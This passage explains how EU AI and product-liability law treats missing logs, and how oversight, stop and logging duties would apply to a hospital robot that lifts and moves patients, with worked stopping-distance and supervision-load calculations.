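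The effect of a missing log depends on why it is missing. If the manufacturer has the log and withholds it, the presumption applies. If the product never recorded events that the law required it to record, the injured person can argue that it broke a safety requirement. Article 12 counts identifying risks among the purposes of logging, which weakens any defence that a log only documents harm and doesn't prevent it. If the manufacturer deleted the log after the legal minimum period, it no longer has the evidence to disclose. A court can still ease the burden of proof if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the injured person and a defect is likely.

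A manufacturer also needs the log for its own defence, since it may be the only evidence that the AI worked correctly. In the Therac-25 cases, the lack of a record made it harder to show that the machine was at fault. Under the new directive, a missing record is more likely to hurt the manufacturer's case.

### A robot that moves hospital patients

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed in a sling and drives them to the scanner on its stretcher. An AI agent plans the lift and the route, and a separate AI camera system stops the robot when someone steps in front of it. Both are safety components, the camera system because its purpose is to protect people and the agent because a badly planned lift could drop a patient.

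Which rules apply depends on how product law classifies the robot:

| The robot is | Is its AI high-risk? | Source of the oversight and logging rules |
|---|---|---|
| A medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes | AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, from August 2028 |
| A machine that needs an outside assessment | Yes | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with added AI requirements by August 2028 |
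| A low-risk device or machine that its manufacturer may assess alone, with no condition about standards | No | The ordinary rules for that product |

A robot's row depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose and the device's risk class, so two similar robots could end up in different rows. A robot that falls under both product laws would be harder to place.

**What people must be able to stop.** If the first row applies, staff must be able to interrupt both the driving and the lifting. A stop button alone would not make the driving safe. Suppose the robot moves at 0.8 metres a second and needs 0.3 metres to brake. A nurse walking beside it takes 1.5 seconds to notice a child and press the button, while the camera system reacts in 0.2 seconds. The robot then travels

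with the nurse: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5 metres

with the camera: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.46 metres

If the child steps out one metre ahead, only the camera system stops the robot in time. The button is useful for slower problems, such as a patient who feels ill or a robot that has collected the wrong person.

The robot also has to halt in a safe state, and which state is safe changes during the journey. If a stop cuts the power during a lift, the hoist must hold the patient's weight and let staff lower the sling by hand. In a corridor, standing still is safe for most patients, but not for one with ten minutes of oxygen left, so staff need a way to push the robot by hand.

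**What the robot must log.** The AI Act doesn't list entries for a robot like this, but its general purposes would cover sudden stops, sensor faults and failed lifts. Some useful entries have no clear legal basis:

| Entry | Does a rule call for it? |
|---|---|
| Emergency stops and sensor faults | Yes, under Article 12 if the robot is a high-risk medical device |
| Updates to safety software after sale | Yes, under the Machinery Regulation if it applies |
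| Name of the nurse who approved the lift | Not expressly |
| What the nurse's screen showed about the sling | Not expressly |

If a patient falls, the last two entries would help show whether the nurse overlooked a loose strap or the screen wrongly showed it as fastened. The hospital should ask for these entries before it buys the robot, because it may not be able to add them later.

None of these laws specifies whether a nurse must approve each lift. Approval would make sense, because a fall can cause lasting injury and a nurse can check the sling before the lift begins. In practice the provider may decide through the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires the hospital to follow. If they call for a nurse's approval, the hospital must arrange it.

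The laws also set no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. If each of ten robots independently needs help 5% of the time, the chance that at least two need it at once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9%.

For about five minutes in every hour, one supervisor would have to leave a robot waiting, possibly with a patient in its sling.

Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to tell patients that AI is controlling the robot. The hospital must inform staff who will be subject to a high-risk system at work, but its duty to inform other people applies only when a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III makes or supports decisions about them. National law and the hospital's own policy determine whether a patient can insist on two nurses and an ordinary trolley instead.
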